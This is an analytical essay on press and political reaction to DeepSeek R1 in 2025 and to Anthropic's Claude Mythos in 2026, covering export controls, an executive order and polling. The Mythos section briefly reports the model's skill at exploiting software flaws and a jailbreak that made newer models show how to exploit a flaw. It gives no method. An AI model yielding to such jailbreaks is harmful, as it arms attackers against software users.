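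## Why was DeepSeek R1 called a "Sputnik moment", and what did that lead to?

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as a research lab under High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released a model called R1. A week later, American investors, reporters and politicians were comparing it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. R1 is a useful case because much of what alarmed them, including the low cost of training, had been public for a month before the burst of news coverage.

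### A month between the facts and the shock

In late December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, the general-purpose model it later built R1 on. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. Specialists noticed at once. The technology site Maginative quoted a 26 December post in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, marvelled that DeepSeek had trained such a good model on "a joke of a budget". The newsletter article *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* reported that V3 had needed less than a tenth of the computing time of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta.

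R1 wasn't a complete surprise either. Heim and Huang pointed out in the newsletter ChinaTalk that benchmark results for a preview version had been public since November. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reported that it scored 79.8% on American competition mathematics problems, against 79.2% for o1, then OpenAI's leading public reasoning model. But on short factual questions, R1 scored 30.1% against o1's 47.0%.

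On Sunday 26 January, six days after the release, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". By the next morning the phrase was in a Fortune headline, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* (Hetzner, 2025). Hetzner wrote that China had perhaps caught up with the United States and might be about to overtake it.

Parkin (2025), in *Media Insights*, counted more than 63,000 media mentions of DeepSeek on that Sunday alone, out of about 70,000 worldwide around those days. The count comes from Agility PR Solutions, which sells media monitoring. The date looks doubtful because it would put about nine in ten mentions on a Sunday and very few on the Monday, when Nvidia's shares collapsed. Parkin also mentions a stock market decline for OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares. The size of the surge is easier to believe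 than its exact day, and its timing roughly matches that in the Bluesky study.

Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, lost 17% of its value on Monday 27 January. According to MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US*, the $593 billion loss was the largest any company had suffered in one day on Wall Street. The shares rose almost 9% the next day, recovering a little under half of the loss.

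DeepSeek's costs hadn't changed over the weekend, and S&P Global called the response to V3 "delayed but market-altering". But far more people now knew about the company. Within about two days, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American app store, Andreessen posted about R1, and newspapers ran the story, so we can't tell from the share price which of these alarmed investors. Some investors may also have ignored a cheap model until its maker matched OpenAI.

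The pattern of losses suggests that investors were thinking more about demand for chips than about national rivalry. *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP published by Fortune, reported that Nvidia and another chipmaker, Broadcom, were down by 15% or more at midday while Meta was up. Meta builds models but also buys enormous numbers of chips, so it stood to gain from cheaper training. If investors had simply feared that China was winning, Meta's shares should have fallen too, as Microsoft's and Google's did.

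### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek calculated its figure by multiplying the hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed for sale to China under the American export rules of 2022.

| Stage of training V3 | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
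| Learning to follow instructions | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figure in the first row follows from other numbers in the same report. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and each trillion took 180,000 chip hours. That gives 14.8 × 180,000 = 2,664,000 chip hours, or about 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips.

Some people thought DeepSeek had made the figure up. On 24 January the entrepreneur Neal Khosla posted that the company was "faking the cost" to hurt American AI companies. The evidence is against him. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that a model with V3's size and amount of training data should need about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Anyone can confirm the model's size because DeepSeek published its weights, but the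 amount of training data is the company's own claim. The estimate therefore shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, but it doesn't verify them as an audit would.

The figure is still a small part of what it cost DeepSeek to develop its models. DeepSeek itself wrote that it covered only the official training run. Heim and Huang, and a Just Security article that Heim wrote with Konstantin Pilz, list more of what is missing:

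- earlier research and trial runs, including ideas that failed
- salaries
- collecting and preparing the training data
- buying chips and building data centres (DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 H800s, and the V3 run used about 4% of that number)

The total also depends on the rental price, since every extra dollar an hour would add $2.8 million. The total is the cost of V3, not R1.

DeepSeek disclosed R1's training cost in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper. R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, used 512 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. R1 itself used 512 chips for about 80 hours, or 41,000 chip-hours, and creating training examples took another 5,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the total of 147,000 comes to $294,000. Adding the cost of the V3 run brings this to about $5.9 million, so R1 raised the cost by only 5%. This total leaves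 out the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips, as well as everything in the list above.

### How reporters used the figure

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was the price of one training run, but an AFP story in Fortune wrongly reported that the company said it had "spent only $5.6 million developing its model". AFP called the sum peanuts compared with the billions that American companies had invested in AI. Most of those billions pay for data centres, staff and years of future work, so AFP was comparing the cost of one run with the spending of whole companies.

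Comparing one training run with another is fairer, but the cost of American training runs is uncertain. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* compares V3's $5.6 million with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, while noting that DeepSeek's overall costs were much higher. Pilz and Heim pointed out that American companies had never published their actual training costs. When chief executives mention hundreds of millions of dollars, they probably include hardware, staff and research.

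Pilz and Heim also thought that V3's efficiency was in line with earlier progress. They estimated that better algorithms alone halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months, which cuts it to an eighth in two years. On this view, the news was that a Chinese company with restricted access to chips was keeping up with the trend, a less dramatic claim than that it had overturned the economics of AI.

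The confusion returned with the September disclosure. CTV News ran a Reuters story under a headline saying that DeepSeek's hit model had cost just $294,000 to train. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that this was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the underlying model. A reader of only the AFP and Reuters stories could have concluded that the cost of the same model had fallen nineteenfold since January.

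Nvidia's shares did not crash again, even though $294,000 was far lower than $5.6 million, which suggests that a startlingly low number is not enough to cause a panic. By September, investors had already had eight months to think about cheap Chinese models.

### What 1957 led to, and whether R1 was similar

The Soviet Union put Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. According to RUSI, the launch caused panic in the United States about a gap in space technology. In 1958 President Eisenhower argued that American leadership and security would be at risk if the gap remained, and the government set up NASA soon afterwards. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act that year, which paid for teaching in science, mathematics and languages. Calling something a Sputnik moment therefore suggests both that a country has fallen behind and that it should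 make a large national effort to catch up.

There was a reasonable case for the comparison. Many American technology companies had not expected a serious Chinese rival, and R1 roughly matched the best publicly available reasoning model despite American rules meant to hold Chinese developers back. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that six months earlier, few people in the West other than AI specialists had heard of DeepSeek.

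The case against the comparison is stronger. In CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan argued that Sputnik owed little to American expertise, whereas DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips and drew on American research. The Soviet programme was also secret, while DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its methods, so American companies could copy whatever worked. Only one country can be first to launch a satellite, but AI developers overtake one another every few months. In the RUSI article, Huw Roberts added that Western companies already knew many of the techniques and had more computing power to apply them.

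Heim and Huang also pointed out that American laboratories keep their most capable systems private for a while, so comparing public models can make the gap look smaller than it is. Parkin found the same point in some of the coverage, which mentioned that OpenAI already had a stronger model, o3, that was not yet generally available.

Atalan concluded that R1 was not a Sputnik moment "yet". Roberts suggested that the name would fit if China gained a slow but large economic advantage by using cheap AI across its industries, or if its scientists succeeded with a different approach that American companies had neglected, such as brain-inspired AI. R1 met neither condition, since it followed the same general path as o1.

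Some analysts suspected that Beijing had staged the shock. Heim and Huang thought releasing R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration was clearly meant to shake American confidence, and Atalan thought the government had probably coordinated R1 with three other Chinese releases. Neither article offers direct evidence, and Atalan mentions a simpler explanation, that all four came out just before the Lunar New Year holiday. The Soufan Center (2025) cites research by the firm Graphika, which found that accounts linked to the Chinese state had amplified praise for DeepSeek before the shares fell. That shows an attempt to influence opinion, but not that it made much difference.

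### The race frame before R1

The idea of an AI race with China was already familiar in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* starts its history in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer cites New Yorker reporting that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

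Companies went on to use the frame for many purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt used the threat from China to argue for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. In 2024 Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website to warn Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". On 21 January 2025 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". R1 had been released only the day before, so it probably did not prompt the advertisement.

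People who agree that there is a race disagree about how to win it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has used the idea of a race to argue for stricter controls on selling chips to China. Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology widely, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that Chinese systems should run on American chips. Andreessen mostly called for less regulation, whereas the US government responded to Sputnik in 1958 with public spending.

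Transformer's article argues against the race frame and discloses that its main funder has also supported groups that lobbied for chip controls. It has good evidence that companies repeated the frame, because testimony, advertisements and official submissions are public. It is harder to establish whether the companies persuaded officials or told them what they already believed.

News about R1 then repeated the frame. Parkin found that American coverage often treated DeepSeek as a threat to US technological leadership, while Chinese outlets celebrated it as a national success. By contrast, Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for Rest of World, told Columbia Journalism Review that DeepSeek's researchers were discussing technical problems with American colleagues on social media and seemed to regard their work as a scientific result they were proud to share.

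Zhou's account also helps explain why few readers heard this version. She said that an American chief executive with a success goes on television the next day, but Chinese entrepreneurs avoid attention and fear that foreign reporters will put their words into a political story. Few foreign correspondents can get visas to work in China. With DeepSeek's staff mostly absent from the coverage, American investors and executives such as Andreessen and Wang had more influence over how people interpreted R1.

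### What politicians did

The Daily Wire quoted Trump telling House Republicans on 27 January that he had "been reading about China" over the last couple of days, and about a company there, DeepSeek, with a cheaper way of making AI. This is unusually direct evidence that a president learned about a model at least partly by reading, although he may have meant briefing papers as well as newspapers. He called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also said cheaper AI would be good if the claim about the company's method was true, but added that "nobody really knows if it is", which was more careful than much of the coverage.

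Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune that DeepSeek seemed to have blindsided the administration. Yet most of the policies people linked to R1 predated its release.

| Policy | Date |
|---|---|
| First broad American controls on AI chip exports to China | October 2022 |
| Tighter controls, which covered the H800 | October 2023 |
| Controls on exports of high-bandwidth memory | December 2024 |
| "AI diffusion" rule, limiting chip exports to most countries | 13 January 2025 |
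| Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI | 20 January 2025 |
| Stargate, a private $500 billion plan for AI data centres | 21 January 2025 |
| Andreessen's post and Nvidia's fall | 26 and 27 January 2025 |

Sacks said that R1 showed Trump had been right to repeal Biden's order. But Trump had signed the repeal on the day R1 came out, so R1 can only have been a justification after the fact. The political scientist John Kingdon observed that advocates often have a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. The response to R1 fits that description well, and so does the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, before the share fall.

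The measures that clearly followed R1 were narrower. Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI* reported that Australia told public servants to delete DeepSeek from government devices because of concern about the data the app collected. In February 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill to keep DeepSeek off American federal devices, modelled on the ban Congress had applied to TikTok in 2022. Senator Josh Hawley had already proposed a much broader bill to cut ties between American and Chinese AI development. Policymakers can support a device ban without believing in an AI race, since its purpose is to stop a foreign company from collecting officials' data.

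Congress also gave DeepSeek a good deal of attention. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington research institute, testified about the company, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee used the race frame in the title of its *Roundtable on DeepSeek, Export Controls, and the AI Arms Race*. The speakers included former officials who had worked on China policy and export controls.

### The dispute over chip controls

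Policy analysts disagreed most sharply about whether R1 proved that the export controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers with fewer chips learned to use them better. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), published a day later, called that reading shortsighted. Two other pieces took positions in between. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, Ball (2025) thought that R1 left the case for controls intact but exposed weaknesses in American AI policy, while RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called for smarter controls.

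The dates weaken the claim that the controls had failed. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which it bought before the October 2023 rules stopped their sale to China. Heim and Huang wrote that, for DeepSeek's purposes, these chips performed about as well as the H100s sold in America. R1 therefore shows what a Chinese company could do with good chips it had bought legally, but it is little evidence of how the company would manage without them.

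Heim and Huang expected the controls to have more effect later, when Chinese data centres needed replacing. They also argued that training is a poor measure of the controls' effect. AI companies use 60% to 80% of their computing power to serve customers, so a company short of chips may be able to train one excellent model but not offer it to hundreds of millions of people. Liang himself had said that DeepSeek's problem was "the embargo on high-end chips", never money.

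Brookings could still be partly right. Scarcity can make engineers more inventive and still leave them worse off than they would have been with more chips, and nobody can know how DeepSeek would have done with unlimited access to Nvidia's best products. One of the few points of agreement was that the existing rules had gaps. Heim and Huang identified the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China, as one.

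The United States then both tightened and loosened its export controls. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for exports of the H20 to China, but in July it agreed to let sales resume. In May it abandoned the diffusion rule, which CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) had introduced to listeners a week before R1 came out. This inconsistency suggests that R1 did not convince officials of a particular view of the controls.

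### Did voters take up the race frame?

Polls suggest that Americans accept part of the "Sputnik moment" framing. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. According to *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or higher. Concern about China becoming the leader was about as high.

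RAND took this as strong support for the White House's position, but respondents could agree that leadership mattered without giving anything up. The polling firm Change Research asked about the trade-off. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules on AI even if that meant losing the lead to China. More Republicans supported stricter rules than opposed them. The firm got a similar result in March 2025, two months after R1, when most voters also wanted to preserve America's lead and slow China down.

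These answers are consistent if voters want to win the race without sacrificing safety. They agree with politicians about the rivalry but disagree with the remedy many companies propose. The result calls for some caution, because respondents can choose safety in a survey without living with the economic or military consequences of falling behind.

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults which country was ahead in AI. *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports that 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Even alarmed commentators on R1 mostly did not claim that China was ahead. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to put the United States ahead (16% against 9%), but 36% of each group put China ahead.

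Believing that China is ahead doesn't seem to make most people anxious to catch up. In the same survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead. The share was higher among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%), and among people aged 65 and over (56%) than those under 30 (26%). Comparing Pew's figure with RAND's 72% can't show a decline in enthusiasm, because the two surveys offered different answer choices.

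It is unclear how much of this is due to DeepSeek. The pollsters all asked their questions after January 2025, so there are no earlier answers to compare, and the experiment on race messages described earlier could not isolate the effect of the race frame either. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership in AI but were no more worried about Chinese leadership in it. It concluded that the worry came from people's general view of China. If so, news about R1 would have given them an example of something they already feared.

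Americans also downloaded DeepSeek's app more than any other in both the Apple and Google stores in the week when commentators were calling it a threat.

### DeepSeek's later models

By 2026 some researchers in the United States and elsewhere were using DeepSeek's newer models in their work. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a biology project whose AI agents used DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash. At list prices the two models cost $3,339, out of a project total of $7,703. Press coverage of V4 can't be compared directly with that of R1, because Agility's count ended in January 2025 and the project's spending doesn't measure public reaction.

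Any successor to R1 would probably draw a smaller reaction, because a second strong, cheap model from the same company is less surprising and so less likely to work as a focusing event. DeepSeek also did little to attract attention. Reuters noted in September 2025 that Liang and his company had largely disappeared from public view since January, apart from a few product updates.

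## How much did news coverage of Claude Mythos change US policy?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but on 2 June he signed his own, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to see powerful models before their release. Ten days later his Commerce Department sent Anthropic a much harsher order, and the company shut off two newer models for all its customers. Alarmed news stories accompanied each step, as did private briefings, phone calls and lobbying. The dates suggest that senior officials learned about Mythos mainly from Anthropic, and that the press had more influence on what happened afterwards, especially abroad.

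The effect of news coverage is easier to isolate for Mythos than for DeepSeek R1 because almost nobody could try Mythos for themselves. Even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the leading American cyber agency, had no access some weeks after the launch, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. Most officials could therefore know only what they read or were told.

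### Fourteen weeks of events

The right-hand column of this timeline shows when the press first reported each event, which is often later than the event itself.

| Date (2026) | Event | First press report |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Anthropic's draft announcement of Mythos leaks | Same day |
| About 31 March | Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent question technology chiefs about AI security | 10 April |
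| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts its release | Same day |
| 7 April | Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Powell warn bank chiefs about Mythos | 9 April |
| 10 April | Canada's finance ministry, central bank and banks discuss cyber risks | Same day |
| Mid-April | Mythos worries officials at the IMF and World Bank spring meetings | 16 April |
| Late April | White House officials brief AI companies on early plans for an order | Early May (the draft order itself on 4 May) |
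| 21 May | Trump postpones signing the order | Same day |
| 2 June | Trump signs a revised order | Same day |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Same day |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using both | Almost at once |
| 26 June | The government lets some American companies use Mythos again | Same day |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | Same day |

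### The leak and the announcement

Mythos first made news by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft blog post that described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned that similar models would soon exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic blamed human error, closed off the store and confirmed that it was testing the model.

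The leaked draft already contained a plan for a restricted release, so bad publicity did not cause it. Anthropic intended to start with organisations that could use Mythos to strengthen their own software. According to the draft, it also planned to start slowly because the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release.

Anthropic reported in its finished announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without finding the flaw. Anthropic let eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, use the model, along with more than 40 other organisations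 that maintain important software.

News stories got some of these details wrong. Reuters reported that about 40 technology companies would have access and named Microsoft and Google as examples, but those two were among the eleven partners, not the 40 others. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* called OpenBSD and the Linux kernel "security firewalls", though neither is a firewall. These errors did little harm, but reporters who couldn't use the model also had to take its maker's word for the larger claims. Officials could act on those claims before anyone had checked them, so whether experts judged them correctly is a separate question.

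### Who told the officials?

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had been in "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about what Mythos could do in attack and defence. A source quoted in *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, said the company had briefed senior officials and key people in industry before the release. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* mentions such briefings in Britain too.

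About a week before the announcement, Vance and Bessent held a call with technology chiefs about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026) lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the participants, along with the heads of Google's parent company, OpenAI, Microsoft and two cybersecurity firms. The public learned of the call only on 10 April, when CNBC reported it. So Bessent had spoken to Anthropic's chief executive before Anthropic made any official public statement about Mythos's launch.

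Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that Bessent and Powell had gathered the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury at short notice on Tuesday 7 April, the day of the launch. Most were already in Washington for another event. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, but his bank was already a partner in Project Glasswing.

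The meeting happened before several days of alarming headlines about the launch could build up. That matters more than the two-day gap before Bloomberg's story, which proves little by itself because the press always reports private meetings after they happen. GZERO Media puts the meeting three days after the launch, which would make it look like a response to the coverage, but Bloomberg and Reuters both say it was on the Tuesday.

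The leak complicates this argument because Fortune had published the main warnings on 26 March, about five days before the call with Vance, so an official could have read them there and started asking questions. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg gives the date on which Anthropic first briefed the government. If the briefings began before 26 March, officials learned little from the leak. If they began afterwards, the Fortune story may have started the whole sequence, although it consisted largely of Anthropic's own words.

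Press reports also depended on private meetings. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources familiar with the Treasury meeting. From 9 April, reporters could write that the Treasury and the central bank had evidently taken a company's description of its own product seriously, which was a stronger story than the description alone.

### What officials gave as their reasons

The clearest statement from a named official came from Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, on Fox News on 10 April. He said Bessent had wanted to make sure the banks knew about the cyber risks, and that there was "definitely a sense of urgency". He added that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". That made the restriction sound like an arrangement with the government, but the leaked draft shows that Anthropic had planned a limited release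 on its own.

Vance had championed deregulation. According to TheWrap, he became more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos and told the technology chiefs that they all needed to work together. This is the most direct account of a senior official changing his mind, and the reported cause was a briefing rather than news coverage. The account comes from reporters, not from Vance.

None of these explanations mentions the news, whereas Trump said he had "been reading about China" when DeepSeek R1 caused alarm. The omission is only weak evidence that coverage had little influence, because it sounds better for officials to say they acted on expert advice than on a headline. An official may also ask for a briefing because of a news story and later remember only the briefing.

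Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, names neither Mythos nor Anthropic, and refers only to "new national security considerations" that come with advanced AI. But almost every instruction in it concerns cybersecurity, including better defences for government systems, a Treasury clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, and a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The order therefore addresses the danger that Anthropic had described to officials and the press had repeated, but few of people's other concerns about AI.

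### Plans that were older than Mythos

On 20 March, less than three weeks before the launch, the White House published a legislative framework that would have left AI companies largely free of regulation. GZERO Media and others treated the contrast with May as a possible U-turn. But the March document already called for agencies to have the technical capacity to understand the most advanced models and the national security questions they raise.

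On 4 May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order on testing new models. Axios's *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported a related plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments wanted to use. Both of its unnamed sources said the plan was fairly far along, and one said work on it had begun before Mythos.

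If that source was right, Mythos did not create official interest in testing. But the Pentagon plan covered models that governments would use themselves, while the order covered models that companies were about to release, so work on the plan does not show that work on the order was also under way. The source was also anonymous, and the White House called all discussion of possible orders speculation.

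Government access to safety information was an even older idea. Biden's 2023 order had required developers to submit the results of their own safety tests, and several companies also had agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Kingdon's observation about solutions that wait for a problem applies here, as it did to R1. But while politicians mostly used the news about R1 to justify what they already wanted to do, after Mythos an administration that had spent a year removing safety rules took up ideas it had previously rejected.

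### Why the order took until June

Officials soon disagreed in public. Hassett said that new models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", referring to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. According to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, quickly played this down. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

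Sacks argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, so American laboratories were not the real problem and the country should strengthen its computer systems now. Civilian and national security parts of the government were also competing to do the testing. CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, but days later its staff were told to take the web page down. Axios's source did not know why.

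Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and technology executives were already travelling to the ceremony when he called it off. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes calls to Trump from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build advanced AI. Two other developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated that they favoured the voluntary testing scheme.

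According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, Sacks feared that voluntary testing would in practice become a licensing requirement for releasing a model, and that a later president could make the testing compulsory. A June article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that this concern was more legally revealing than the more prominent complaint about losing the race with China.

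Twelve days later Trump signed a version that differed little from the draft. The most important change shortened the maximum period of government access before a model goes to other trusted partners, from 90 days in the May draft to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, adds that some industry officials had wanted 14 days and that the final text gave the Commerce Secretary a role that was not in the draft.

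Lobbying therefore had a clearer effect on the order than news coverage did. It delayed the signing by twelve days and cut the access period by two thirds, but it did not stop the order, even though Trump had said in May that he disliked parts of it and had postponed the signing indefinitely.

### Rival models, voters and the midterms

Other models also had these abilities. In February OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had found previously unknown flaws in working software. Neither release led to an executive order. That may be because Mythos was much more capable, because withholding a model makes a better story than releasing one, or both.

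GPT-5.5 is a better comparison. OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute both tested it and found it almost as capable as Mythos. OpenAI also limited it to approved users, though less strictly than Anthropic limited Mythos. Yet Kahn reported that the government examined OpenAI's plans to widen access less closely than Anthropic's, some of which the White House blocked. If capability alone had determined policy, the government should have treated the two companies similarly.

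Mythos was widely discussed in Washington, but factors other than publicity could also explain why officials treated it differently from GPT-5.5. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its Claude models without restrictions. Unauthorised users had reached Mythos through an outside vendor, which gave officials a practical reason to worry about wider access. Mythos also came first, so officials may have been better prepared by the time they considered GPT-5.5.

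GPT-5.5 probably also made the order more likely by making Mythos harder to treat as a special case. Mythos had been a single withheld model from a company that the Pentagon distrusted, but now two companies had similar models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described Mythos as the first model to cause panic but not the last, since OpenAI had matched it and Chinese laboratories were trying to.

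Public opinion plausibly helped cause the order, but it doesn't explain its contents well. Polls already showed that Americans were uneasy about AI before Mythos. In May more than 60 conservative figures, including the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging Trump to test and approve powerful models before their release. A poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models for safety before release. The institute published the poll on 22 May, a day after Trump postponed the signing, and may have worded the questions to favour its own position.

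Voters were mostly worried about jobs, schools, children's mental health and data centres near their homes, none of which the order addresses. If the November midterm elections had been the main reason for the order, a stronger or broader one would have made more sense. Polls and the elections may still have led Trump's advisers to think that doing nothing was unwise, without determining what the order contained.

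The actions of other lawmakers are also hard to trace to Mythos. Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's report on Washington, describes a 269-page draft bill that two members of the House released on 4 June. Given its length, some of the work probably came before April. The House science committee approved ten AI bills on 25 June. The House numbers bills in the order they are introduced, so H.R. 2385 was much older than the five recent bills numbered between 9333 and 9372. The recent bills included a voluntary scheme for reporting flaws in AI systems, which Mythos may have influenced. In May, Illinois passed a law on audits of advanced models, but based it on 2025 laws from California and New York.

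### The June controls

The export controls of 12 June concerned different models from the one announced in April, though they are often treated as another result of that announcement. On 9 June Anthropic released the publicly available Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the government then told Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

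The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had found ways to do this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said that the decision had apparently followed a report from Amazon, a partner in Project Glasswing. According to the law firm Steptoe, the jailbreak made the model point out security flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit one.

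The accounts differ on who found the problem, but in none of them were officials responding to a news story. Coverage of the new models also had only three days to create pressure. Coverage since April may have made officials more likely to see a jailbreak as an emergency, but two months of briefings on the same danger may have done the same. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the motive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". In either case, coverage of Mythos explains little of the decision.

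The government eased its export controls in stages. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported the first easing on 26 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls four days later, after a review. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new safety filter that the department's AI laboratory had tested.

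### Did Mythos change the terms?

Analysts disagree about how much policy changed. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, argues that Mythos "altered the calculus". In his account, companies used to train, test and release their models freely, but now depend on an improvised licensing system with secret standards. To have the June controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, which Rinehart regards as coercion. He also quotes a national security contact's remark that "No one cared about AI until Mythos". The remark reflects the mood but is an exaggeration, since members of Congress had introduced 221 AI bills in 2024.

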